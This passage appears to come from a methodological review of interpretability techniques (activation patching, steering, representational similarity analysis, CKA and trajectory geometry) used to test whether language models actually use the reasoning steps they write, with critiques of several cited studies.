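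The gap between text editing and patching was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step problems. This result favours the paper's interpretation, because a constant rate of patch failure can't explain the difference. Perhaps the model solves short problems directly from the prompt, so a patch at one position competes with an answer held elsewhere, while an edit to the visible text overrides that answer. However, patching succeeded between 75% and 79% of the time at every length. The gap narrowed because text editing became less effective on longer problems, and it isn't clear why.

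Patching the step at all layers at once would be a useful further test. If the rate rises to about 88%, the cases missed at layer 8 came from reading in lower layers. If it stays near 77%, the visible error in the edited text becomes a more likely explanation, which strengthens the claim of overstatement.

Models sometimes correct an error edited into a step, which lowers the text-edit score even though they processed the step. These scores are therefore not always upper bounds, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also advise treating them that way.

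### A score of zero for the same model

Another patching study reached the opposite verdict on Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took hidden states from a prompt without a chain and patched them into the chain's positions in a prompt with one. They measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell, and called this $\Delta_{\text{chain}}$. For the control, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$, they patched equally many random positions outside the chain and averaged over several draws. They counted any rise in log-probability as zero. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) at one layer is

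$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

If the chain patch lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, the CMI is 0.5. The CMI compares the two effects and gives little indication of how large either is. It is set to 0 if the sum is below 0.0001, and its denominator is kept at 0.001 or above. These limits are so low that falls of 0.0006 and 0.0002, which barely affect the answer, still give a CMI of 0.4.

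On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000, with no effect at any layer. The highest average was 0.123, for Phi-mini-MoE. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues say scores near zero may mean that the model bypasses its chain of thought, but they warn that the information may instead have moved to other positions.

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

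| | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Sathyanarayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Written by the model | Facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset |
| Donor | A chain with a different name in the step | A shorter prompt with only the question and answer |
| Outcome | The answer changes to a predicted target | The reference answer loses log-probability |
| Task | Looking up made-up words | General knowledge |
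| Layers | Mainly layer 8 | Average over all 36 |

The layers can't explain the disagreement, because an average of zero with no active layers means no single layer showed an effect. The task probably explains some of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measured how much a chain helps two other models of similar size on StrategyQA. LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy was 75% with a chain and 64% without one, and Qwen 2.5 7B's was 74% with a chain and 69% without. On GSM8K, LLaMA's accuracy was 85% with a chain and 9% without.

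The donor prompt is a bigger problem because it is so short that most of the chain's positions have no counterpart in it. The positions just after the question do have counterparts, but these contain the words "Final answer" and the answer itself. Patching those states into the chain could make the reference answer more likely, and the index would record that as zero. The control is also flawed. Both prompts begin with the same question, so the hidden states there are identical and swapping them does nothing. Whenever the random positions fall in the question, the control makes the chain look more important than it is.

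The StrategyQA result also comes from only 20 questions, and the experiment did not record whether the models could answer them. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt that Qwen3-4B uses the steps it writes on lookup problems. The near-zero scores on TruthfulQA are even less informative, because the "chain" in those prompts was just the sentence "Let's think step by step."

The table of results also appears to contain a copying error. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, with a mean CMI of 0.0107, 32 layers, and effects only in layers 29 to 31. But Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so its row was probably copied from phi-2's. The paper uses Qwen3-0.6B as its example of a model that follows the chain in late layers, so that claim needs checking against the original data.

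### Moving chain states into a run without a chain

Patching can also go in the other direction, from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. This tests whether a hidden state contains enough information to produce the right answer, so it is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. It can't show that the original run used the state.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, saved a model's hidden states on GSM8K problems at every token of the chain of thought and every second layer. They then patched these states, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that told the model to give only the final number. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right with this prompt alone and 84.6% with a chain of thought. The paper reports a "recoverability" of 99.5% with patching.

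That figure counts a problem as recovered if at least one patch gives the right answer. A typical chain of 179 tokens, patched at 16 layers, allows almost 2,900 patches. If each had only a 1 in 500 chance of success, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of problems. Neighbouring patches are not independent, but the calculation shows that a figure near 100% could arise even if single patches rarely worked. The success rate of single patches, which ranged from 18% to 33% across LLaMA's layers, is more informative.

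Even these successes don't show that the answer was in the hidden state, because the patches seem to work mostly by getting the model to reason in text again. After many patches, the model ignored the instruction to give only a number and wrote out a new solution. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain, but only 10.8% of the time when it answered at once, hardly better than the 8.7% without any patch.

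A control with random vectors gives partial evidence that the content of a patched state matters. Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases, and the success rate fell steadily as the random vectors became less similar to the original states. But the team left out patches that had failed, some of which would have succeeded with a random vector. A fair comparison would measure the success rates of real and random vectors over all patches.

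In their follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that 17% of individual hidden states from the chain of thought gave the right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they separately averaged the states that gave right answers ($c^+$) and those that gave wrong ones ($c^-$), then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt towards $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$. This raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it used a chain of thought.

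The method uses the correct answers to decide which states count as having worked, so the average favours whatever leads to the right answer. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model could have answered without a chain. Turning the state towards $c^-$ instead gave an accuracy of 9%, far below the direct prompt, as expected if the selection passes on information about the answer. Using a single direction for a whole task, which can't pass on the answer to each question, brought no improvement.

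Two other studies suggest that some of the benefit comes from a general switch to reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched the outputs of attention heads, the units within a layer that each perform their own attention operation. Patching one head did little, but patching a selected group moved the model's output towards what it produced with a chain. Patching in head outputs from a different question's chain also helped, though less, and random activations did not. Numbers from another problem can't help solve this one, so part of the effect must be general. The experiment covered only 32 problems and a model with half a billion parameters.

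In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They patched 20 features from a prompt with worked examples into a plain prompt. This raised the probability of the correct answer in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter one. The hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the result concerns the effect of the worked examples rather than of a written chain.

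### Steering whether the model uses a step

Instead of replacing a hidden state, an experimenter can add a vector to it, which is called steering. Zhao and colleagues looked for a vector that controls whether the model uses a step. They took the hidden states at the last token of steps with high and low True-Thinking Scores (their measure of a step's influence on the answer), averaged each group and subtracted:

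$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{high}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{low}})$$

They then tested $v$ on steps with altered numbers. If the model still answered correctly, they added $v$ to every token of the step and checked whether the answer became wrong. If the altered step had led to a wrong answer, they subtracted $v$ and checked whether the answer became right again. The table shows the share of answers that changed on MATH, with each result taken at the best layer. They computed $v$ from a different set of problems.

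| Model | Right to wrong, $v$ (random vector) | Wrong to right, $-v$ (random vector) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 family, 7B | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |

In the DeepSeek model, the vector clearly has an effect that a random vector doesn't. Adding it also increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%, which is consistent with the vector controlling how much the model uses the step. The evidence for Llama is much weaker, especially in the second test. Random vectors often restored the right answer, probably because disturbing the altered step in any way makes its false number harder for the model to read.

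Another weakness of the first test is that it counts every wrong answer as a sign that the model has started to follow the step, when steering might instead have damaged the computation. Counting only the wrong answer that the model would give if it followed the step would fix this.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the vector to self-checks, using cases in which the model had written a correct check but still gave a wrong answer because of errors in earlier steps. Steering the check recovered the right answer in at most 51% of cases. Damage alone would rarely produce a right answer, so this is better evidence that the vector makes the model use the step. The 51% still needs to be compared with the rate for a random vector, because random vectors often worked in the second test.

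### Edits trained to reproduce a change in behaviour

Patching requires a donor run whose tokens line up with those of the original run. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training a small network to make the edits. The paper studies the effect of a suggestion in the prompt rather than of a reasoning step. The model had to judge whether a story's author was in the wrong, and in half of the prompts the user said they thought the author was. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, and the model explicitly mentioned it in at least 113 of 500 responses.

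The team kept the response fixed and computed the model's next-token probabilities at each point in it, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without. They then trained the small network to edit the hidden states at a middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. The network's score is the share of the original KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities that its edits remove.

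Such a network might learn edits that have nothing to do with how the model normally works, so the team used it only to find promising positions and then tested them with ordinary patching. Many of the positions were in the final question or at punctuation and line breaks. Patching all of these together recovered 19.3% of the difference in the DeepSeek model and 16.2% in Gemma-4-E4B. The sets of positions they tried recovered about 2 to 8 times as much as the same number of random tokens. Over 80% of the suggestion's effect remained unexplained, so the effect is probably spread over many positions.

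The same method could test a reasoning step by keeping the later text fixed, comparing the next-token probabilities after "16-3-4=9" and "16-3-4=11", and training edits to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Im and colleagues suggest intervening on reasoning steps as future work.

They also trained a version of the network to reproduce the hidden states instead of the output probabilities. This version came closer to the target hidden states than the one trained on the output, but it recovered only 20.4% of the difference in the DeepSeek model's output, compared with 47.8%. In Gemma, it could make the output less like the target. Two similar hidden states can therefore lead to different behaviour, because a small difference in a direction that the later layers use can affect the output more than a large difference in a direction they don't use.

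## Comparing the structure of hidden states across problems

When a token changes, almost every number in the later hidden states changes at least slightly, and the size of that change is hard to interpret by itself. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead uses the distances between the hidden states of different problems. If a model's hidden state for the egg problem is close to its hidden state for one problem and far from its hidden state for another, RSA measures whether this remains true after researchers alter a step in every chain.

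The method comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it as a way to relate brain activity to behaviour and to computer models. A brain scan might have 1,000 measurement points and a model 500 units, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which point. But a researcher can show the same images to a person and a model, make a table for each of the distances between its responses to those images, and correlate the two tables.

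Two runs of the same language model don't have this matching problem, since each coordinate of a hidden state plays the same role in both. The tester can therefore also measure directly how far each state moved. This distance is worth reporting alongside RSA because RSA ignores some large movements.

### Six distances from four problems

The tester runs the model on $N$ problems with their clean chains and takes one hidden state $h_i$ from each. For every pair, Ye and colleagues calculate the correlation distance

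$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(h_i, h_j),$$

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the coordinates of the two states. The tester then does the same for the altered chains, ranks the $M = N(N-1)/2$ distances in each table and correlates the ranks. If there are no ties and $r_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$, this rank correlation (Spearman's) is

$$\mathrm{RSA} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k r_k^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

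Suppose there are two problems about selling food (eggs and apples) and two about travel (a bus and a train):

| Pair | Clean distance | Altered distance | Clean rank | Altered rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, apples | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Eggs, bus | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| Eggs, train | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5 | 6 |
| Apples, bus | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| Apples, train | 0.50 | 0.45 | 6 | 5 |
| Bus, train | 0.15 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 |

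The squared rank differences add up to 4, so RSA is $1 - 24/210 \approx 0.886$.

The score of 0.886 looks high, but it mostly shows that food problems still resemble each other more than they resemble travel problems. There are only 24 ways to match the four clean problems with the four altered ones, and two of them give this score. One is the correct matching, and the other swaps the two food problems, eggs and apples.

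More problems make such coincidences rarer. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) put the minimum for a shuffling test at seven problems, and their software requires 20. A set of 100 problems gives 4,950 distances, but they are not independent, because each hidden state contributes to 99 of them. The tester should therefore compute a confidence interval by resampling problems, not pairs. If a resample contains the same problem twice, the tester should drop any pair made of two copies of that problem, because the distance between them is zero in both tables and would raise the correlation.

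### Where to take the hidden states

An alteration can't affect the hidden states before it. If the tester changes "16-3-4=9" to "16-3-4=11", the RSA score must therefore be 1 up to and including the equals sign, so those scores are no evidence about the model. They can still be used to check the software, since a score clearly below 1 before the alteration means that the two runs are misaligned.

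Averages over the whole chain are misleading for the same reason. If RSA is 1 at the fraction $f$ of positions before the alteration and $r$ at every position after it, the average is $f + (1-f)r$. With $r = 0.3$, the average is 0.44 for an alteration a fifth of the way through the chain and 0.86 for one four fifths of the way through. Average RSA would be higher for later alterations even if every alteration had the same effect on the states after it. Deleting the steps after the altered one makes this worse, because it leaves fewer positions that could differ.

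The altered token is also a poor place to measure, since its state differs simply because the text does. It is better to measure at a later token that is the same in every chain and in both runs, such as the colon in "Answer:", because any difference there must have come through attention.

The result also depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the vectors at the colon are the same in every run. In the last layers, the state at the colon mainly determines the next token, so a fall in RSA may give no information beyond the answer itself. Ye and colleagues use the middle layer and report that RSA and their trajectory measure vary by less than 0.2 between layers. That difference could still change a conclusion, so it is better to report results for every layer.

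A table can also include several tokens from each problem. Ye and colleagues slide a three-token window along the chain and stack the three states from every problem, which gives 300 states and 44,850 pairs for 100 problems. This can inflate RSA if the chains share a template. Suppose the window always covers an equals sign, a number and a line break, and states for the same kind of token are always closer together than states for different kinds. About a third of the pairs then take the lowest ranks in both tables, which alone gives an RSA of about 0.66, even if the distances are otherwise unrelated. Calculating a separate table for each kind of token avoids this problem. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed a similar problem in neuroscience, where a standard way of estimating brain activity adds spurious structure to the similarity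 table.

### RSA can stay at 1 while every answer changes

RSA and the answers can come apart in both directions. To see this, imagine hidden states with just two coordinates, and a model that answers "yes" when the first is positive and ignores the second:

| Problem | Clean | Shifted | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (-4, 0) | (1, 9) |
| B | (2, 4) | (-3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| C | (3, 9) | (-2, 9) | (3, 15) |
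| D | (4, 15) | (-1, 15) | (4, 4) |
| Answers | All yes | All no | All yes |
| RSA with the clean states | | 1 | -0.77 |

The shift subtracts 5 from every first coordinate. All four answers change, but the straight-line (Euclidean) distances don't, because adding the same vector $v$ to two states leaves their difference as it was:

$$(h_i + v) - (h_j + v) = h_i - h_j$$

The scrambling exchanges the second coordinates between problems. This rearranges the distances so thoroughly that RSA turns negative, while the answers stay the same.

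Correlation distance doesn't remove the difficulty. A common shift usually changes it, but a reflection need not. Let $w$ be the direction that separates "yes" from "no", so that the model answers "yes" when $w \cdot h_i > 0$, and suppose the coordinates of $w$ sum to zero. Then replace each state with

$$h_i' = h_i - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h_i}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

This reverses the sign of $w \cdot h_i$, so every answer changes. The mean and length of each state and all the inner products between states stay the same, so the correlation distances don't change.

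A real experiment could produce nearly the same shift by accident. Suppose the tester adds 2 to the number in every altered step, and the model represents the size of a number along a single direction. The model might then follow every altered number while RSA stays near 1. The tester can avoid this by changing the numbers by different amounts in different problems.

These examples count against a common reading of the score, shared by Ye and colleagues, that a high RSA in later layers implies the written steps have become irrelevant to the computation. A high RSA only means that the distances have kept the same order, and the answer to every question could still have changed. A low RSA can also come from changes that have no effect on the rest of the model.

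### Large differences and important differences

How often this happens in practice depends on what makes hidden states differ most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in the hidden states. Along the two directions with the most variation, the hidden states near the output formed two clusters, split entirely by the easy fact.

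In one network, the team then moved the hidden states along the direction for a single fact. This could change the network's output for that fact on every input without changing its output for the other, and the hard fact needed a much smaller movement than the easy one. A small movement barely changes the distances between hidden states, so RSA is least sensitive to the features that can be changed with the smallest movements.

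RSA scores also did not reliably show which networks did the same job. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could score as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features.

In a chain of thought, the topic of the problem may be an easy feature of this kind and the running total a hard one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, found something similar in language models that read logical deductions. They wrote versions of each argument with the same logical form but different topics and languages. The hidden states clustered by topic, while the logical form showed up in the differences between the states of successive steps, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. When they shuffled the steps, those differences became much less similar, but the states themselves remained similar.

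RSA on raw hidden states may therefore mostly measure whether the hidden states still encode the topic, which doesn't change when a number is altered. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that RSA differed more between tasks than between models. To reduce this problem, the tester can use one template with different numbers, so that every problem has the same topic, or calculate RSA on the differences in hidden states between steps.

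### Similarity inherited from the input

Two tables can also agree because both reflect the same input. Images that look alike, for example, produce similar early states in almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this in image-recognition networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a method related to RSA that compares tables of similarities instead of distances and gives a score from 0 to 1. In the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it adapted to other images scored only 0.95.

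Their correction measures the distances between the inputs themselves, $D^0_{ij}$, and subtracts the part of each table that these predict:

$$D'_{ij} = D_{ij} - \hat\alpha D^0_{ij}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i<j} D^0_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} (D^0_{ij})^2}$$

The RSA version then correlates the ranks of what is left. With the CKA version, the related networks scored higher than the random ones, as they should (0.72 versus 0.43).

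The correction worked less well deeper in the network. The team tested at eight depths whether each score could distinguish related networks from random ones. Corrected RSA succeeded every time at the first two depths and almost never at the other six. This may be partly because the formula has no intercept. If the distances in a deep layer are all close to 10 regardless of the input, the formula still subtracts a multiple of $D^0_{ij}$ from both tables, which gives them a shared pattern they did not have before. Adding an intercept to the regression solves this.

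For chains of thought, $D^0$ could come from the hidden states at the end of the question, since they are the same in both runs. The corrected RSA would then show whether the alteration changed the structure that the chain added. However, if the model has already solved the problem by that point, the correction would also remove part of the computation.

### Different codes for the same function

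Theoretical work shows that hidden states and function can separate even further. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks that multiply the input by two matrices in turn, $y = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1,$$

so a network with the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ gives exactly the same outputs. Its hidden states are $Qh$ instead of $h$, and the distances between them can be almost anything. In a non-linear network that classified handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

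The training data fully determine a linear network's similarity table if the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible hidden states and output weights. RSA between two solutions of the same type then reliably tracks function. Requiring a network to tolerate small random changes to its weights favours solutions with small hidden states and output weights, but requiring accuracy on new data does not, so good performance does not guarantee that RSA is informative.

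*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a much smaller change is enough. In its simplest example, four neurons encode a direction on a circle, and each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. Rotating all four preferences together changes the similarities but loses no information, because a suitably rotated readout still recovers the direction exactly. With preferences at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the similarity (inner product) is 0.50 between the directions 0° and 60°, and 0.75 between 60° and 120°. After a 30° rotation, the two values swap, and so would their ranks.

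Both results matter most for comparisons between two models, or between one model before and after further training. They matter less for comparisons of clean and altered chains in one model, because the later layers are the same in both runs and can't adjust to a new code. The main remaining danger there is the one in the scrambled example, where the states change in directions that the later layers ignore.

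### Similarity scores in studies of reasoning

Researchers in this area have mostly used CKA to compare ways of reasoning. *CausalFlip* (2026) compares models trained to answer directly, to write a chain of thought, or to reason about causes without writing the reasoning down. On one set of problems, the CKA at the last token of the question was 0.99 between the written-reasoning and unwritten-reasoning models, and 0.48 between the unwritten-reasoning and direct-answer models. The paper interprets this as evidence that the unwritten-reasoning model has internalised chain-like reasoning. But the states came from the final layer, where they mainly determine the next word, so the high score might only mean that the two models begin their replies similarly.

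*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses CKA on latent reasoning models, which feed hidden states back in as input instead of writing out steps. These states had high CKA scores with the hidden states at the ends of written steps, and the paper concludes that the latent states are compressed versions of those steps.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) gives a reason for caution, though it examines patterns other than CKA. On ProsQA, the hidden states of a latent reasoning model seemed to show a search through several paths at once, but the same pattern appeared in a control model trained the same way without feeding its states back in. Removing the latent steps lowered the first model's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On GSM8K, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so latent steps can matter, but the team had to remove them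 to find out when.

CKA is also biased upward, which makes moderate scores hard to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated hidden states score well above zero when they have many dimensions and there are few examples. If the variation is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions and there are $n$ examples, unrelated states score roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 100 problems, that is 0.33 for 50 dimensions and 0.98 for 4,096. Real hidden states vary mostly in a small number of directions, and a follow-up, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), links the bias to this effective number of dimensions, not to the full width of the model. It also finds that unrelated states score about zero on a debiased version of CKA.

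RSA as defined above doesn't have this bias, because its average over all ways of matching the problems is exactly zero. But both scores are misleading when someone tries many layers and reports only the most striking result. Among 32 chance values, the highest will usually be well above zero and the lowest well below it.

### Baselines for an RSA score

An RSA of 0.60 has no meaning until the tester knows what other edits would give. Suppose the tester compares the clean run with five others and gets these results:

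| Compared with the clean run | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same chain again, with the later steps written afresh | 0.90 |
| Altered step paraphrased | 0.82 |
| Irrelevant number changed | 0.80 |
| Relevant number changed | 0.60 |
| Relevant number changed, problems shuffled | 0.00 |

Repeating the clean run gives the highest similarity score that any other comparison can be expected to reach, given the noise. Nili and colleagues recommend a similar limit for brain data, which they call a noise ceiling. When the model writes its own later steps with some randomness, even two clean runs will differ. If the text is fixed in both runs, the score should be almost exactly 1, and any shortfall comes from rounding error.

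Shuffling the problems shows what RSA scores to expect by chance. The tester leaves the clean table unchanged, randomly reassigns the altered chains to the problems and recalculates RSA, perhaps 999 times. If $b$ of these scores are at least as high as the real one, the $p$-value is $(1+b)/1000$. Gröger and colleagues point out that a tester who reports the best layer has to find the best layer again in every shuffle.

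Scoring above this floor is easy and proves little, since the two runs share the question and most of the chain. As with changed answers, the evidence comes from a comparison with edits that keep the relevant content, which here is the difference of 0.20 between editing the relevant number and editing the irrelevant one.

Paraphrasing usually changes more tokens than corrupting a number, so paraphrases need some care as a baseline. Ye and colleagues limited the length and perplexity of their corruptions but not of their paraphrases. If a long paraphrase lowers the RSA score as much as a one-token corruption, the corruption may still have a larger effect per changed token.

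### Comparing the distances with a prediction

RSA is more useful when the tester predicts the distances before measuring them. Nili and colleagues describe this as the method's main purpose in neuroscience, where researchers use a theory to build a table of predicted distances and test how well it fits the table measured from brain activity.

The tester could write 50 versions of the egg problem with different numbers and alter the first step of each by a different random amount. The differences between the correct intermediate values give one table of predicted distances between problems, and the differences between the altered values give another. If two problems have correct values of 9 and 20 but altered values of 11 and 14, the predicted distance between them is 11 in the first table and 3 in the second. The tester then measures the distances between the hidden states at the colon in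 the altered runs and checks which table matches them better.

A better fit with the altered values than with the correct ones suggests that the written numbers reached that point in the model. The opposite result suggests that the model got the correct values from the question or repaired the step. Ordinary RSA can't separate these cases because it only compares the two runs with each other. A poor fit with both sets of values is ambiguous because the model may represent numbers by their digits rather than their size, so a table based on digits is also worth testing.

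Shuffling only tests whether a table fits better than chance. To test whether one table fits better than another, Nili and colleagues suggest resampling the problems, though they warn that the simple version of this test is slightly too optimistic. When a predicted table contains many ties, for instance because it only records whether two numbers share a last digit, they recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$ instead of Spearman's correlation, which can score such a crude table higher than the true one.

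Even a good fit shows only that the hidden states contain the altered values, so the tester still has to patch those states to find out whether the answer depends on them.

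## Measuring the path of hidden states along the chain

Trajectory measures follow one problem from token to token, whereas RSA compares many problems at one point in the chain. A tester picks a layer, records the hidden state at every token of the chain, and treats these states, $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$, as points on a path, or trajectory. If the model computes with its written steps, altering a step should change where the path goes.

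Some studies use "trajectory" to mean the path a text's hidden states take from layer to layer within a single forward pass. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, averaged the hidden states of short prompts at each layer of three small models and measured how sharply the path turned. The average turn was 41° to 48° for reasoning and analogy prompts, but only 15° to 18° for prompts that differed slightly in wording. A path across layers has the same number of points for every prompt because a model has a fixed number of layers, whereas a path along the chain gets longer with every token the model writes. This growth causes most of the problems described below.

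### Directness and curvature

Directness is the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last, divided by the length of the path between them:

$$D = \frac{\|h_T - h_0\|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|}$$

Directness is 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a path that wanders a lot or returns to its start. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and a path went from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). The two moves have lengths 3 and 4, and the straight line from start to end has length 5, so directness is 5/(3 + 4), or about 0.71.

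Curvature describes how much the path bends locally. One version is the angle between successive moves, which is 90° here. Another is Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points $A$, $B$ and $C$:

$$\kappa = \frac{4 \times \text{area of } ABC}{|AB|\,|BC|\,|AC|}$$

In the example, the Menger curvature is 4 × 6 / (3 × 4 × 5) = 0.4. If every coordinate doubles, directness and the angle stay the same but Menger curvature falls to 0.2, so it is hard to compare between layers whose hidden states differ in size. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first scaling every move to length 1. The curvature for a turn of angle $\theta$ is then $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so at each point it carries the same information as the angle.

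Ye and colleagues call directness the Trajectory Alignment Score (TAS), although it doesn't measure how well one path aligns with another. They credit it to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), but the main text of that paper doesn't define TAS or any other measure of a path. The paper is about how models represent concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" just before they choose a token, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an open question. The citation therefore doesn't support Ye and colleagues' use of directness at a middle layer.

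### Why longer chains look less direct

Directness falls as a path gets longer, even if nothing else about the path changes. Imagine a random walk in which every move has length $s$ and an unrelated direction. The squared distance from start to end is the sum of the squared moves plus terms for how far different moves point the same way. Those terms average out to zero, so the squared distance is about $Ts^2$, and

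$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{T}}{sT} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This gives 0.2 for 25 moves and 0.1 for 100.

Directness falls even faster as the number of moves $T$ grows if the hidden states don't drift and are independent points scattered around a mean. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all pairs of such points are about the same distance $r$ apart. The straight line from the first state to the last then has length $r$ and the path has length $Tr$, so directness is about $1/T$, or 0.04 for 25 moves and 0.01 for 100.

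Long and short chains will therefore differ in directness even if the model reasons the same way in both. The same problem arises when a tester deletes all the steps after an alteration, as Ye and colleagues do. A chain altered at its second step is then much shorter than one altered at its sixth, and would probably have a higher directness even if the model ignored both alterations.

Directness also depends on the spacing of the recorded states. For a random walk of 1,000 moves, it is about 0.03 when the tester records every state and 0.1 when recording every tenth one. Scores from studies with different spacing are therefore not comparable.

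### Correcting for length

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) points out that ecologists who track animals know this issue well. The paper studies how it affects comparisons between easy and hard problems, using 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). It estimates each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

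They then recorded hidden states at every tenth token in five layers of six pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned baseline from the same family, such as QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models solved each problem five times.

To remove the effect of length, they fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens $N$, separately for each model and layer:

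$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The residual $\varepsilon_i$ shows how much more or less direct the path for problem $i$ is than expected for its length. Suppose an easy problem has a directness of 0.05 where the line predicts 0.06, and a hard problem with a longer chain has 0.03 where the line predicts 0.02. The hard problem's path is less direct, but it counts as more direct after correcting for length.

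This is roughly what Gjølbye and colleagues found. Before the correction, harder problems had less direct paths. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was -0.73. After the correction, the medians were:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | -0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | -0.11 |
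| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The paper describes this as a reversal of sign in all three domains. In mathematics, however, the correlation mostly disappears rather than reversing, and it stays slightly negative for the baselines. Reasoning models clearly differ from their baselines only in programming.

The positive correlations are also less secure than the effect of length, because they depend on how the team corrects for length. When the team regressed on $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $\log N$, the results had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. That correlation fell to -0.003 when they took the logarithm of directness as well, and to -0.62 when they compared only chains of similar length. They report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remains under all four corrections, though its size varies.

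The poor agreement with the double-logarithm version is a particular concern. If directness is proportional to some power of length, as in both examples above, its logarithm falls linearly with $\log N$, and the double-logarithm version removes the effect of length exactly. The main correction would then be fitting a straight line to a curve, so the shortest and longest chains would both get residuals that are too high. This could push the correlation with difficulty in either direction. Gjølbye and colleagues checked that the residuals for programming no longer rose or fell with length, but that check can miss a U-shaped pattern.

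They consider the variability of Menger curvature along the path a more stable measure. In programming, its corrected correlation with difficulty was about -0.5 for reasoning models, meaning the path tended to bend more evenly on harder problems. But the correlation was only -0.02 when they compared chains of similar length, the correction that requires the fewest assumptions about the shape of the relationship.

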